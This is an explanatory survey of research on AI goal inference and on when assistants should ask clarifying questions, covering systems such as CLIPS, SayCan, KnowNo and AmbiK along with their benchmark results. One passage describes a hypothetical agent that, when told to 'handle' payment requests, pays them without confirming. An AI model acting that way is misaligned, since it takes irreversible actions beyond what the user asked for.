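A robot rewarded for each object it delivers earns the same reward whether or not it brings the object the woman wanted. In an assistance game, the helper does well only if she gets what she wants, so it benefits from anything that reveals her goal. She also has a reason to make her goal easy to work out, because she benefits when the helper gets it right.

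Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extended the game to let the person speak. Solving such a game exactly is generally intractable, because the best behaviour for each player depends on what the other will do. An exact solution would also assume that people are better strategists than they probably are. The researchers instead settled on a fixed model of the person and worked out how a helper should respond to someone like that. (AssistanceZero, a later system, tackles assistance games with far more possible goals.)

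### How CLIPS works

The CLIPS system assumes that the person has a plan for both herself and the robot. For each possible goal, a planning program works out what the two should do together, allowing for some inefficiency. Because the plan is joint, CLIPS doesn't have to reason about what she thinks the robot thinks she wants.

CLIPS then asks how likely she would be to say what she said if she had that plan in mind. It looks ahead through the plan, drops routine moves such as walking, and keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. From these it forms the commands she might give, each covering no more than three or four actions. A language model then estimates the probability that she would express each command in the exact words she used, after seeing 12 or 18 examples of commands with matching sentences. CLIPS adds up the results over all the commands c:

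P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

The language model therefore only evaluates wording and never has to infer what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues chose models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident.

In one of the puzzles, the person says, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. Those words are unlikely under a plan in which the robot hands over a blue key, so CLIPS lowers the probability of that plan's goal. Plans that use different red keys all fit the words about equally well, so CLIPS has to distinguish them by where she has been walking. CLIPS models the speaker more simply than the Rational Speech Acts model in HandMeThat does, because it treats her choice of which actions to mention as random.

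CLIPS starts by giving every goal the same weight. Whenever the person acts, it multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of that action under the goal's plan. If she speaks, it also multiplies by the probability of her words. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It leaves out the robot's own actions, because otherwise a robot that had been standing still might treat its idleness as evidence that she wanted something she didn't need help with.

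Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. It calculates this for each action open to the robot by estimating the remaining cost of reaching each goal, multiplying each estimate by the goal's probability, and adding up the results.

This can lead to a different choice from simply acting on the likeliest goal. In the example with the sofa, the woman wants a clear sofa with probability 0.6 and only the books with probability 0.4. Suppose the costs, in steps still to be taken, are as follows:

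| Robot's action | If she wants the books | If she wants a clear sofa | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry everything off the sofa | 12 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Pass her the other book | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |

A robot that committed to the most likely goal would carry everything off, because 2 is less than 5. If it were wrong, someone would have to bring back the coat, cushion and remote control. A robot that considered both goals would pass her the book, which is useful for either goal.

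CLIPS does this in a puzzle with two red doors. The person asks the robot to unlock one of them without indicating which, and she might want either the blue gem or the green one. One door leads to both gems, so CLIPS unlocks that one and helps her without finding out which gem she wants. But it evaluates actions as if the robot will know the goal from the next step on, so it assigns no value to an action that only gathers information and would never choose to ask her what she wants.

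### How well it helps

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the tasks include laying a table and getting ingredients ready. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to work out that she needs three of each.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only the person's actions or only their words, and with a literal listener, which used a language model to interpret the instruction and ignored the person's actions. The gem puzzle comparison also included 100 human volunteers and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that could read images. The table gives the probability each assigned to the correct goal,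 the precision (how much of the help it chose was right) and the recall (how much of the right help it chose). The figures come from the paper's corrected version, where GPT-4V's recall is 0.37 rather than the 0.26 first published.

| | Gems: goal | Gems: precision | Gems: recall | Household: goal | Household: precision | Household: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
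| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | – | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | – | – |

(For the gem puzzle, the literal listener is the better of two versions, which carried out the command in the most efficient way.)

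In the household problems, the words-only version brought nearly everything the person needed but also a lot that she didn't, probably because it hadn't seen how many plates she put out. The comparison systems' plans were also longer than those of CLIPS, by 26 to 68 per cent in the gem puzzle and 30 to 48 per cent in the household problems.

CLIPS did slightly better than the average volunteer at identifying the goal, and its choices of help had a correlation of 0.96 with the volunteers' choices. It never reached certainty, but in some problems the evidence fits several goals equally well.

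GPT-4V's result is weak evidence against general models. The model was given only the last frame of each animation and no worked examples, while the volunteers saw the full animations. The model is also three years old.

The more important comparison is with the versions that used only actions or only words, because they are otherwise the same as CLIPS. This comparison supports the claim that an agent should reason about actions and words together, but it does not show that the agent needs Bayes' rule to do so. The tests also suited the method, because the correct goal was always on the robot's list and the simulated person who received the help was a cooperative planner much like the one CLIPS assumes.

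### A goal that isn't on the list

The main objection to explicit goal modelling is that somebody has to supply the possible goals and the model of the person, and either can be wrong. CLIPS considered only four goals in the gem puzzle and between six and twelve in each household scene. The researchers also chose the cost of each action and decided which actions a speaker would bother to mention. For the household scenes, they worked out by hand a formula to estimate how much of each task was left.

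Bayes' rule can't recover a goal that is missing from the list. Suppose the woman is collecting red objects for a photograph, and the books she has picked up happen to be red. The robot considers only the two goals from before, and her behaviour fits both badly, with a likelihood of 0.01 under one and 0.001 under the other. After dividing by the total, the robot is 91 per cent sure of the first. The robot could notice that both likelihoods were very low, but the probabilities it acts on don't show this.

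*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is an example of how much structure people may have to build in. Its system uses logical rules to infer goals. For example, if someone walks to a plate, picks it up and heads for the microwave, the system infers that the goal is to have the plate in the microwave, so the helper can open the door in advance. The system scores each goal using the rules that support it, with weights that it learns. The robot acts on the goal with the highest score, so unlike CLIPS, it would have cleared the whole sofa.

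Cao and colleagues tried this on HandMeThat with a partial view of the room. These are the success rates in per cent, alongside two of the systems they compared it with. Seq2Seq is a network that turns the input text directly into commands, and GEM is a method for learning goals that involve where objects should be:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-guided method | 27.7 | 24.8 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
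| GEM | 24.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Seq2Seq | 25.5 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

If these are the benchmark's own levels (Cao and colleagues also mention dividing episodes by length), the advantage is small where the instruction is enough and large where the robot has to know the goal, as supporters of explicit modelling would hope. But the method fails nearly three quarters of the time at Level 1, where people succeeded in at least 76 per cent of episodes, so something other than goal inference must be limiting it. The comparison also doesn't isolate goal inference, because the system saw people's true goals during training and differs from the others in how it represents the room and chooses its actions.

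They also tested it on Watch-and-Help, where a robot watches someone do a household task once and then helps with the same task in a new home. Their system succeeded only about one percentage point more often than the next best one at both the easiest and hardest levels, but it saved more time.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people must define the properties and relations the rules can mention, and that the quality of the rules depends mainly on this choice. They also supplied simple chains of conditions as prior knowledge. Using the method in a different kind of place could mean defining new properties and relations. An advantage is that a person can read the rules and see why the robot opened the microwave.

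One answer to the objection is to let a language model suggest the goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) did this in a cooking task with a system called BALI, described in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A simulated person states a loose preference, such as something sweet for breakfast, and starts to cook. A language model proposes dishes she might be making and rates how well each fits, then adds and removes dishes as she continues. BALI plans a few steps ahead and chooses the action that best serves the remaining dishes and her stated preferences.

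BALI can also ask questions, but these results are for versions that did not. A mistake is an unnecessary step by the robot, and the last column gives the share of steps at which its best guess was the right dish:

| | Mistakes per meal | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone, no list of dishes | 13.1 | 56% |
| BALI, no list of dishes | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI, with a list of the 30 possible dishes | 1.9 | 63% |
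| BALI, with the list and many ways of making each dish | 0.1 | 68% |

Without a list, BALI was barely better than the language model at naming the dish, yet it made less than half as many mistakes. The right dish was among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, compared with the language model's 87 per cent. So the improvement probably came more from planning ahead for several dishes at once, as with the book that was useful either way, than from a better guess about which one she wanted.

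BALI shows that an agent can manage without a fixed list, but having a correct list cut the mistakes from 4.9 to 1.9, and knowing how people make each dish nearly eliminated them. BALI is also less rigorous than CLIPS, because the language model's ratings are not likelihoods from a model of how people plan. If the language model never proposes a dish, BALI has the same problem as the robot that hadn't considered a photograph.

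### A person who doesn't fit the model

Even with the right goals on the list, the agent may have the wrong model of how the person behaves. The usual formula for noisy behaviour treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones, such as forgetting things, following habits and taking on more than their share of the work. Ying and colleagues noticed that their model's conclusions could change when a person stood still for a few extra steps. The model treats waiting as costly, so waiting presumably raises the probability it assigns to goals that would justify the delay, such as one for which the person needs the robot to finish something. But the person may be reading a message on her phone. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which applies inverse planning to situations described in words, has the same limitation.

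Designers can make the model of the person less rigid. CLIPS considers many values of β, so it can infer that a particular person is careless. In the gem puzzle, it also considers four possible sets of costs, in case the person would rather leave more of the work to the robot.

An agent can also correct its model from experience. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) had one program teach another to arrange three blocks, one plain red, one plain blue and one striped blue. The teacher could mention only one feature of each block, so "put the blue block next to the red block" fitted two goals. The learner inferred a goal with Bayes' rule and then described it back to the teacher. If the teacher inferred a different goal from the description, the learner became less likely to connect that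 description with the goal it had meant.

Some of the teachers had a habit, such as preferring to mention colour over pattern, and their instructions were clear to anyone who knew it. A learner with a fixed model of the teacher kept making errors at the same rate, while one that updated its model learned the habit and performed almost as well as if the teacher had chosen every phrase to be unambiguous. The experiment had only three goals and no human speakers. It also relied on the teacher to confirm or reject each interpretation, which would use up some of the effort a person saves by keeping a request short.

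## The case for leaving goal inference to a general model

CLIPS relied on a list of possible goals, and no such list exists in ordinary life. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence on hand-specified goals as a limitation of Bayesian methods when people can say anything they like.

A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of text what people do in kitchens and living rooms, how they talk while doing it, and what they usually turn out to want. In terms of Bayes' rule, it has picked up something like the prior probability of each goal and the likelihood of the words given the goal, without anyone listing the goals or specifying the probabilities. CLIPS and BALI already get some of this knowledge from language models. Their hand-built parts do the planning and the arithmetic, and a model that reasons well enough might do those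 too.

People who hold this view agree that an agent has to work out what the woman with the box wants, but they expect the model to do it while deciding what to do, and to get better at it as the model improves. If they are right, a separate goal module should become less useful as models improve. On HandMeThat, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues found that success depended mainly on which model they used, up to GPT-5, and on how hard the ambiguity was. However, Wan, Wu and colleagues had earlier got better results by inferring the intention as a separate step.

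A general model may predict what people usually want rather than what this person wants now. A model trained on a lot of text about tidying will predict that the woman wants to box her books, but it also has to detect when she is doing something else.

### SayCan and the spilled drink

Google's SayCan was an early attempt to let a language model interpret requests for a real robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a robot in an office kitchen a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For each skill, SayCan multiplies two probabilities:

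P(the skill is a sensible next step | instruction, steps so far) × P(the skill will succeed | what the robot can see)

The language model scores how well each skill fits the instruction, and a trained network scores how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two scores, adds it to the list of steps so far, and repeats until "done" scores highest. "Pick up the apple" therefore scores badly in an empty corridor, even if the language model rates it highly.

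Google Research's *Towards Helpful Robots* describes how two models responded to "I spilled my drink, can you help?" GPT-3 suggested a vacuum cleaner, and FLAN apologised for the spill. SayCan instead found a sponge and brought it over.

SayCan succeeded largely because its list of skills had already ruled out most wrong answers. The robot had no skill that involved a vacuum cleaner, and a sponge was the obvious choice among the kitchen's 15 objects. SayCan also has no term for what a person was doing before speaking, so it couldn't use that information to work out what the woman meant by "that".

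Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen. People judged the robot's plan correct for 84 per cent of them, and the robot carried out 74 per cent successfully. For 15 loosely worded requests, such as restocking the rice chips on the far counter, they wrote versions that spelled out the action, such as moving the chips there. SayCan planned all 15 loose requests correctly and 14 of the explicit ones. The explicit wording didn't improve the plans, evidently because the language model could already interpret "restock".

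The system did worse with requests like "Bring me a fruit", where the noun could mean several objects, and planned only two thirds of those correctly. It also had trouble with negation, as in a snack that isn't an apple, and with descriptions such as drinks that contain caffeine. Having the model write a short explanation before choosing a skill helped with negation. When Ahn and colleagues replaced FLAN with the larger PaLM and left the rest of the system unchanged, the share of wrong plans fell from 30 per cent to 16. This is the sort of improvement we would expect if goal inference can be left to a general model, though the requests rarely depended on who was asking.

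### Tomcat and the gem puzzle

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested language models on requests that do depend on the speaker's behaviour. They adapted 16 layouts from Doors, Keys & Gems, the puzzle used in the CLIPS experiments. Their agent, Tomcat, is a language model with a long prompt. It receives the layout as text, the movements of a simulated person (the "principal") and an instruction. It then works out which gem the principal wants and writes a plan for both of them.

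Of the 20 instructions, eight were clear, six left out something necessary and six could be read in more than one way. In one scene, the principal stops beside a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" A second red door stands between her and the gem she is heading for, so a helper who understands her goal will bring two keys.

Saad and colleagues tried two prompts. One contained the rules and two worked problems, which was nearly the same information that they gave to 52 students. The other contained seven worked examples with the reasoning written out, plus extra rules, one of which told the model to infer the desired gem from the principal's movements and words. These are the percentages of scenes in which each identified the right goal and put the steps of the plan in the right order:

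| | Goal, two problems | Goal, seven examples | Plan, two problems | Plan, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Students | 80 | – | 71 | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that Tomcat performs comparably to people, which is true of the two larger models with the longer prompt. With roughly the information the students had, GPT-4o found the right goal half the time. The longer prompt helped a great deal, but in it a person explains how to infer goals in this particular puzzle, which is some of the work that a general model was supposed to make unnecessary. The longer prompt added both the seven examples and the extra rules, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

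The sample is also small. GPT-4o's 85 per cent is 17 successes in 20 scenes, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. And the puzzle doesn't test the main advantage claimed for general models, since the only possible goals are the gems on the grid.

Even so, the two larger models did far better with the longer prompt than GPT-4V did on similar puzzles in the CLIPS experiments. The measures differ, but the gap suggests that much of GPT-4V's failure came from how the researchers presented the task. In one of Saad and colleagues' scenes, only 56 per cent of the students understood what the principal wanted, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both got it right with the longer prompt.

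Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with goals. In the scene with the two red doors, DeepSeek-R1 fetched one key under either prompt and wrongly reported that walls blocked the way to the other.

Tomcat also had to label each instruction clear or unclear. Judging by the scores, GPT-4o labeled all 20 unclear when given the shorter prompt. With the longer prompt, it still labeled five of the eight clear instructions unclear. An agent that can't tell when it has been told enough may guess or ask questions unnecessarily.

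### Watching where the person goes

The same difficulty arises when the person keeps moving after she has spoken. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) starts from the request "Can you bring me a cup?" Someone putting on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink probably wants a dirty cup from another room, while someone at the bathroom sink probably wants a clean one.

In the simulated houses, a robot first explores, then a person asks it for something and walks off. She might ask for a mug and say she will be taking a bath. If the house has two bathrooms, the robot should follow her just long enough to see from her path which one she is heading for, then go for the mug. If there is only one bathroom, it should go for the mug at once.

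Min and colleagues built one planner on GPT-4o and gave it regular updates on her movements. Every 20 steps, the planner checked whether there was enough evidence of where she was going, and if there wasn't, the robot followed her. With perfect vision and grip, the robot delivered the object in 75 per cent of the tasks in which her destination was ambiguous, but in only 15 per cent of those in which it was clear. With a simpler GPT-3.5 planner, which decided at the start, the rates were 65 and 4 per cent.

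The planners did badly on clear tasks because they kept following the person when there was only one place she could plausibly be going. A robot that followed her for more than 50 steps in a clear task failed even if it later brought the mug, so about three decisions in a row to keep following were enough to fail. In ambiguous tasks, the GPT-4o planner often stopped following too soon.

Some of the caution may have been reasonable, given how little information the planner had. It received her path as a line of text listing the rooms roughly ahead of her, and it had to infer what each room was from the furniture the robot had detected. A person watching her would have seen much more. In one example prompt, she says she will be washing vegetables, and three of the eight rooms contain a fridge, two of them in the direction she is walking.

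The planners did better when the person stayed put. On a measure that gives full marks only for success by an efficient route, the GPT-4o planner scored 81 out of 100 in unfamiliar houses when it had to put an object somewhere. It scored 52 when the person had moved the object, and 38 when she was walking and it had to find her. Common sense about houses was enough for many of the placement tasks, but the other tasks required the planner to keep track of what she had done.

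Min and colleagues also gave the robot correct plans, so it did not have to interpret the instructions. It still succeeded in only 49 to 63 per cent of tasks, depending on the type, when it used ordinary vision and a simple method of gripping.

These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. They show that a general model can produce sensible guesses about what people do in bathrooms and still be bad at determining when it has enough evidence.

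### A speaker who doesn't mean what context suggests

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested more recent models on a different kind of evidence about the person, the reliability of her earlier requests. A builder places coloured blocks on a grid according to written instructions. Some instructions are complete, but others leave out a colour or a number. For example, the speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of them. Most people assume the two blocks should also be blue.

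The builder works for two speakers in turn. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when it matches what the builder has just built, so the natural guess is always right. Literal Lisa leaves out details just as often, but the natural guess is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. The builder sees what the speaker wanted after each structure, and can learn that what Lisa says is true even when what she seems to imply is not.

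Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They had dropped three other models after a pilot, one for building inaccurately and two for being fully confident whatever the instruction, so the models they tested had already shown some sensitivity to ambiguity. On complete instructions, all three built the right structure more than 95 per cent of the time, whoever was speaking. The other results should therefore be interpreted knowing that the models could do the building.

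The models also made the natural guess without any examples or advice on how to fill the gaps. With Pia, GPT-5.1 made it for 98 per cent of incomplete instructions, Claude for 92 and Gemini for 89. This is good evidence for the general-model view, because nobody had to program the assumption that an unmentioned colour stays the same.

With Lisa, GPT-5.1 and Gemini began to try other colours and heights, making the natural guess 79 and 70 per cent of the time, while Claude stayed at 92. The models also rated their confidence on a four-point scale. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 was about 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini about 0.3 and Claude 0.1. On complete instructions, the speaker made no difference, so the models were less confident with Lisa only when her instructions left something out. GPT-5.1 adjusted quickly when the speaker changed, much as people did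 in an earlier study with the same instructions. Gemini remained somewhat distrustful of Pia when Lisa had come first.

Guessing at random is a poor response to Lisa, since the missing colour could be anything. In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per structure and always got a correct answer. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

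Whether the builder should guess or ask depends on p, the probability that the natural guess is right. Guessing is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, and asking is worth 5 if the builder then builds correctly, so guessing is better only when p is above 0.75. For Pia, p is 1, so the builder should never ask her about a gap. For Lisa, p is one third, which makes a guess worth about −3.3 points, so the builder should always ask her. A flawless builder who knew both speakers from the start would finish with 340 points. One who asked about every gap would get 280, and one who always made the natural guess would get 240.

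None of the models came close to treating the speakers differently:

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

The question counts are averages for 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. Gemini asked about practically every gap, whoever had left it, and GPT-5.1 asked about practically none. GPT-5.1 is the most striking case, because in the first experiment it had shown the clearest drop in confidence with Lisa. It could register that she was unreliable when someone asked for a rating, but it didn't use that to decide whether to ask her a question. (The totals imply only four sessions per model, so Claude's extra question for Lisa may be chance.)

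Gemini obtained the missing detail nearly every time but still built about 14 per cent of the structures incorrectly. Not knowing what the speaker wanted can't explain those failures.

People are the natural comparison, but the human participants did a version of the task in which typing a question carried no penalty and brought no answer. Half of them never asked one. The others asked questions on 37 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 28 per cent of Pia's. People did distinguish between the speakers, though not by a huge margin, and they had less reason to than the models did.

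When Bila and colleagues prompted the models to compare the two speakers, the models rated Pia as easier to follow and Lisa as leaving out more information, although both had left out the same amount. The speakers differed in whether their omissions meant what they appeared to mean.

A supporter of explicit modelling could reasonably say that a very simple program would have done better here. It would tally how often the natural guess had been right for each speaker, and ask whenever that rate fell below three in four. But someone would have to know in advance that speakers differ in this way. CLIPS has no such tally and would go on trusting Lisa. The models had the whole history and needed only to use it. They were good at guessing what a typical speaker would mean but poor at acting on evidence that this one was different. All three date from 2025, and later models may well use such evidence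 better.

### What the developers ask of their models

Anyone who types a request to a chatbot is leaving goal inference to a general model, and two of the largest developers have published how they want their models to do this. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the aims and standards that people leave unstated. A robot would be reading the woman too literally if it handed her a cushion, and too liberally if it fetched the book, taped up the box and arranged for a courier, even if she did intend to post it.

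OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) strikes a similar balance. OpenAI wants its assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, but not to pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor implies. This applies within what OpenAI calls the chain of command, under which the assistant follows users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other topics, such as how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

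OpenAI and Anthropic both describe good judgment in ordinary language and train their models towards it, without asking for a separate goal module or a list of possible goals. This puts the general-model view into practice on a very large scale. However, their documents describe intended behavior and don't measure what the models do. OpenAI calls the Model Spec an outline of "intended model behavior", and Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

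## The case for asking the person

When the woman's books are all packed and "that" could mean either the tape or the pen, she could tell the robot which one she means in one word. A list of possible goals or a better language model wouldn't let the robot work this out.

Researchers who favour asking start from cases where the available evidence fits two outcomes equally well, so the missing fact has to come from somewhere other than inference. Level 4 of HandMeThat consists entirely of such cases, as when someone packing a picnic wants an apple but any fruit would fit. An agent can improve its guesses by learning that people want apples more often than bananas, but it still won't know what this particular person wants.

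The same problem arises in software, where a wrong guess can be hard to undo. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests. The user might want the agent to pay them, reject them or just report them, but the agent assumes it should pay the overdue ones. They argue that when the words and the context leave several interpretations open, the agent can't reliably infer the right one, and should show the user the requests and ask.

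The robot could also wait until the woman reaches for the flaps of the box, which would suggest that she wants the tape, but by then she may be about to fetch it herself.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. The standard one compares two costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. If a question always gets the right answer, the agent should ask when

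(1 − p) × L > c

An agent should ask when the expected loss from acting on its best guess is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 10 and a question causes a loss of 2. At 70 per cent confidence, acting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so the agent should ask. At 90 per cent, the expected loss is only 1, so it should act. The two options are equally good at 80 per cent.

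The threshold depends on the stakes. If paying the wrong request would mean a loss of 1,000, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.8 per cent sure. If bringing the wrong object would mean a loss of only 3, the robot should pick up the tape, even if it is only 50 per cent sure. The woman will probably say "no, the pen" before it gets far, so the robot can learn what she wants without asking. When either of two books will do, the robot should never ask, because a wrong guess does no harm.

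The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent confident. An agent that reports 90 per cent but is right only 70 per cent of the time will act and lose 3 points on average, when asking would have lost 2. An agent that reports 70 per cent but is right 90 per cent of the time will ask and lose 2 points, when acting would have lost 1 on average. With these numbers, each fault wastes 1 point, the first through too many mistakes and the second through needless questions that annoy the person.

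People also don't always know the answer. If r is the probability that asking resolves the ambiguity, the agent should ask only when r × (1 − p) × L > c. If r is one half, asking at 70 per cent confidence prevents an average loss of only 1.5, which is less than the c of 2. At that value of r, the agent should ask only when its confidence is below 60 per cent.

c is the hardest number to supply. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three drawbacks to asking questions when an agent is working through a long task alone: a question interrupts the person, it delays the work while the agent waits, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. They endorse the principle that an agent should ask when the value of the information outweighs these drawbacks, but they leave quantifying the drawbacks to later work.

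### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early robot system that decides when to ask without needing calibrated confidence from the model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

KnowNo's main example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", given when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses an option by its letter, and KnowNo uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as its confidence in that option.

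Before using the robot, the researchers collect scenarios, usually 400, and label the right option in each. Suppose they want the robot to succeed 85 per cent of the time. They score each scenario as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means low confidence. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st, because 85 per cent of 401 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the model gave the right option a confidence of at least 0.2 in about 85 per cent of the scenarios.

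In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, it keeps both, and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85 and no other option reaches 0.2, the robot goes ahead. (The actual threshold is slightly stricter, so that the target holds with 99 per cent probability for the particular 400 scenarios the researchers drew.)

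As long as the new scenarios come from the same source as the old ones, the right option will be in the set at least 85 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is very inaccurate, because the threshold is based on the model's results on known cases. A worse model has to ask more often. In kitchen tasks with an 85 per cent target, KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5, and met the target with both.

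The guarantee also depends on the person always answering correctly, the written description of the objects in the room being accurate, and the robot being able to carry out the step it chooses. It holds on average across scenarios, so a robot could meet its target overall while often failing on one kind of request.

In the kitchen test with PaLM-2L, asking questions raised the share of correct plans from 62 per cent to 87 per cent. KnowNo completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, mostly because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person whose preferences it only partly knew. The arm had to ask at least once in 92 per cent of the trials to reach a target success rate of 75 per cent.

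A target success rate differs from the cost rule, though. If a wrong plan loses 10 points and a question loses 2, the kitchen robot that never asked would lose 3.8 points per task on average, and KnowNo about 2.6. A robot that always asked would lose only 2, if every answer led to the right plan, so the 85 per cent target was too low for those values. KnowNo has no information about such losses, so it can't detect this, and it applies the same threshold whether a mistake would put the wrong snack in a drawer or a metal bowl in the microwave.

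### Ambiguities that don't need a question

KnowNo asks when the model rates several options as likely, but people leave out many details that they expect a listener to fill in. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether robots can tell these details from the ones worth asking about. It has 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each made up of a clear task and an ambiguous one with nearly the same wording. In one pair, the clear task asks the robot to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug, while the ambiguous task just says "a mug" when there is also a glass one.

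Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous tasks by the knowledge that would resolve them:

- In 42 per cent of them, the answer depends on the person's preferences, as with the mugs, so the robot should ask.
- In 42.5 per cent, common sense is enough. A robot told to toast bread should use the toaster without asking.
- In 15.5 per cent, the robot needs to know about safety, such as which plates can go in a microwave. It should usually work this out too, but an obvious question is less annoying if a mistake could start a fire.

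They base this division on Grice's maxims. If someone wants a salad made with unwashed vegetables, it is up to them to say so.

KnowNo and several alternatives were tested on models from 2023 and 2024. LAP also considers whether each option is possible and safe. LofreeCP estimates confidence partly from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The table shows how often, in per cent, some of these combinations of method and model asked for help. A good robot would have a high number under preferences and low numbers everywhere else.

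| | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The methods differ widely in how often they ask, but none asks noticeably more often when the answer depends on the person. With Llama-3-8B, KnowNo did about as well as chance at deciding when to ask.

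This looks odd for a method with a guarantee, since Ivanova and colleagues set a target of 80 per cent, yet with GPT-4, KnowNo's options contained only 2 per cent of the keywords describing what people wanted in the preference tasks. They attribute the rarity of questions to overconfidence, because the GPT models gave nearly all their confidence to one option. But a correctly chosen threshold should compensate for overconfidence. Another likely cause is that their prompt included only the four options the model had generated and left out KnowNo's fifth. If none of the four was right, no threshold could have put the right one in the set. KnowNo did much better when they reran it on its own test data with GPT-3.5, succeeding 79 per cent of the time. Those tasks involve one step and three or four objects, while a typical AmbiK plan has seven steps and the kitchen has about 23 objects.

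AmbiK also leaves out anything that happened before the request. Ivanova and colleagues point out that "put the cup on the kitchen table" is clear just after "bring me the ceramic cup", but AmbiK treats it as ambiguous whenever there are two cups. A robot that knew what had happened earlier could skip some of the questions AmbiK requires.

The models are old, but the newer ones in Bila and colleagues' block-building experiment also failed to match their questions to the speaker.

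### What a missing detail costs in a long task

Kitchen tasks show whether an agent asks at the right time, but not how much the answer helps. Pu and colleagues measured this on longer tasks in LHAW. It takes tasks that agents can already do, removes information from the instructions, and compares how well the agents perform with and without someone to ask.

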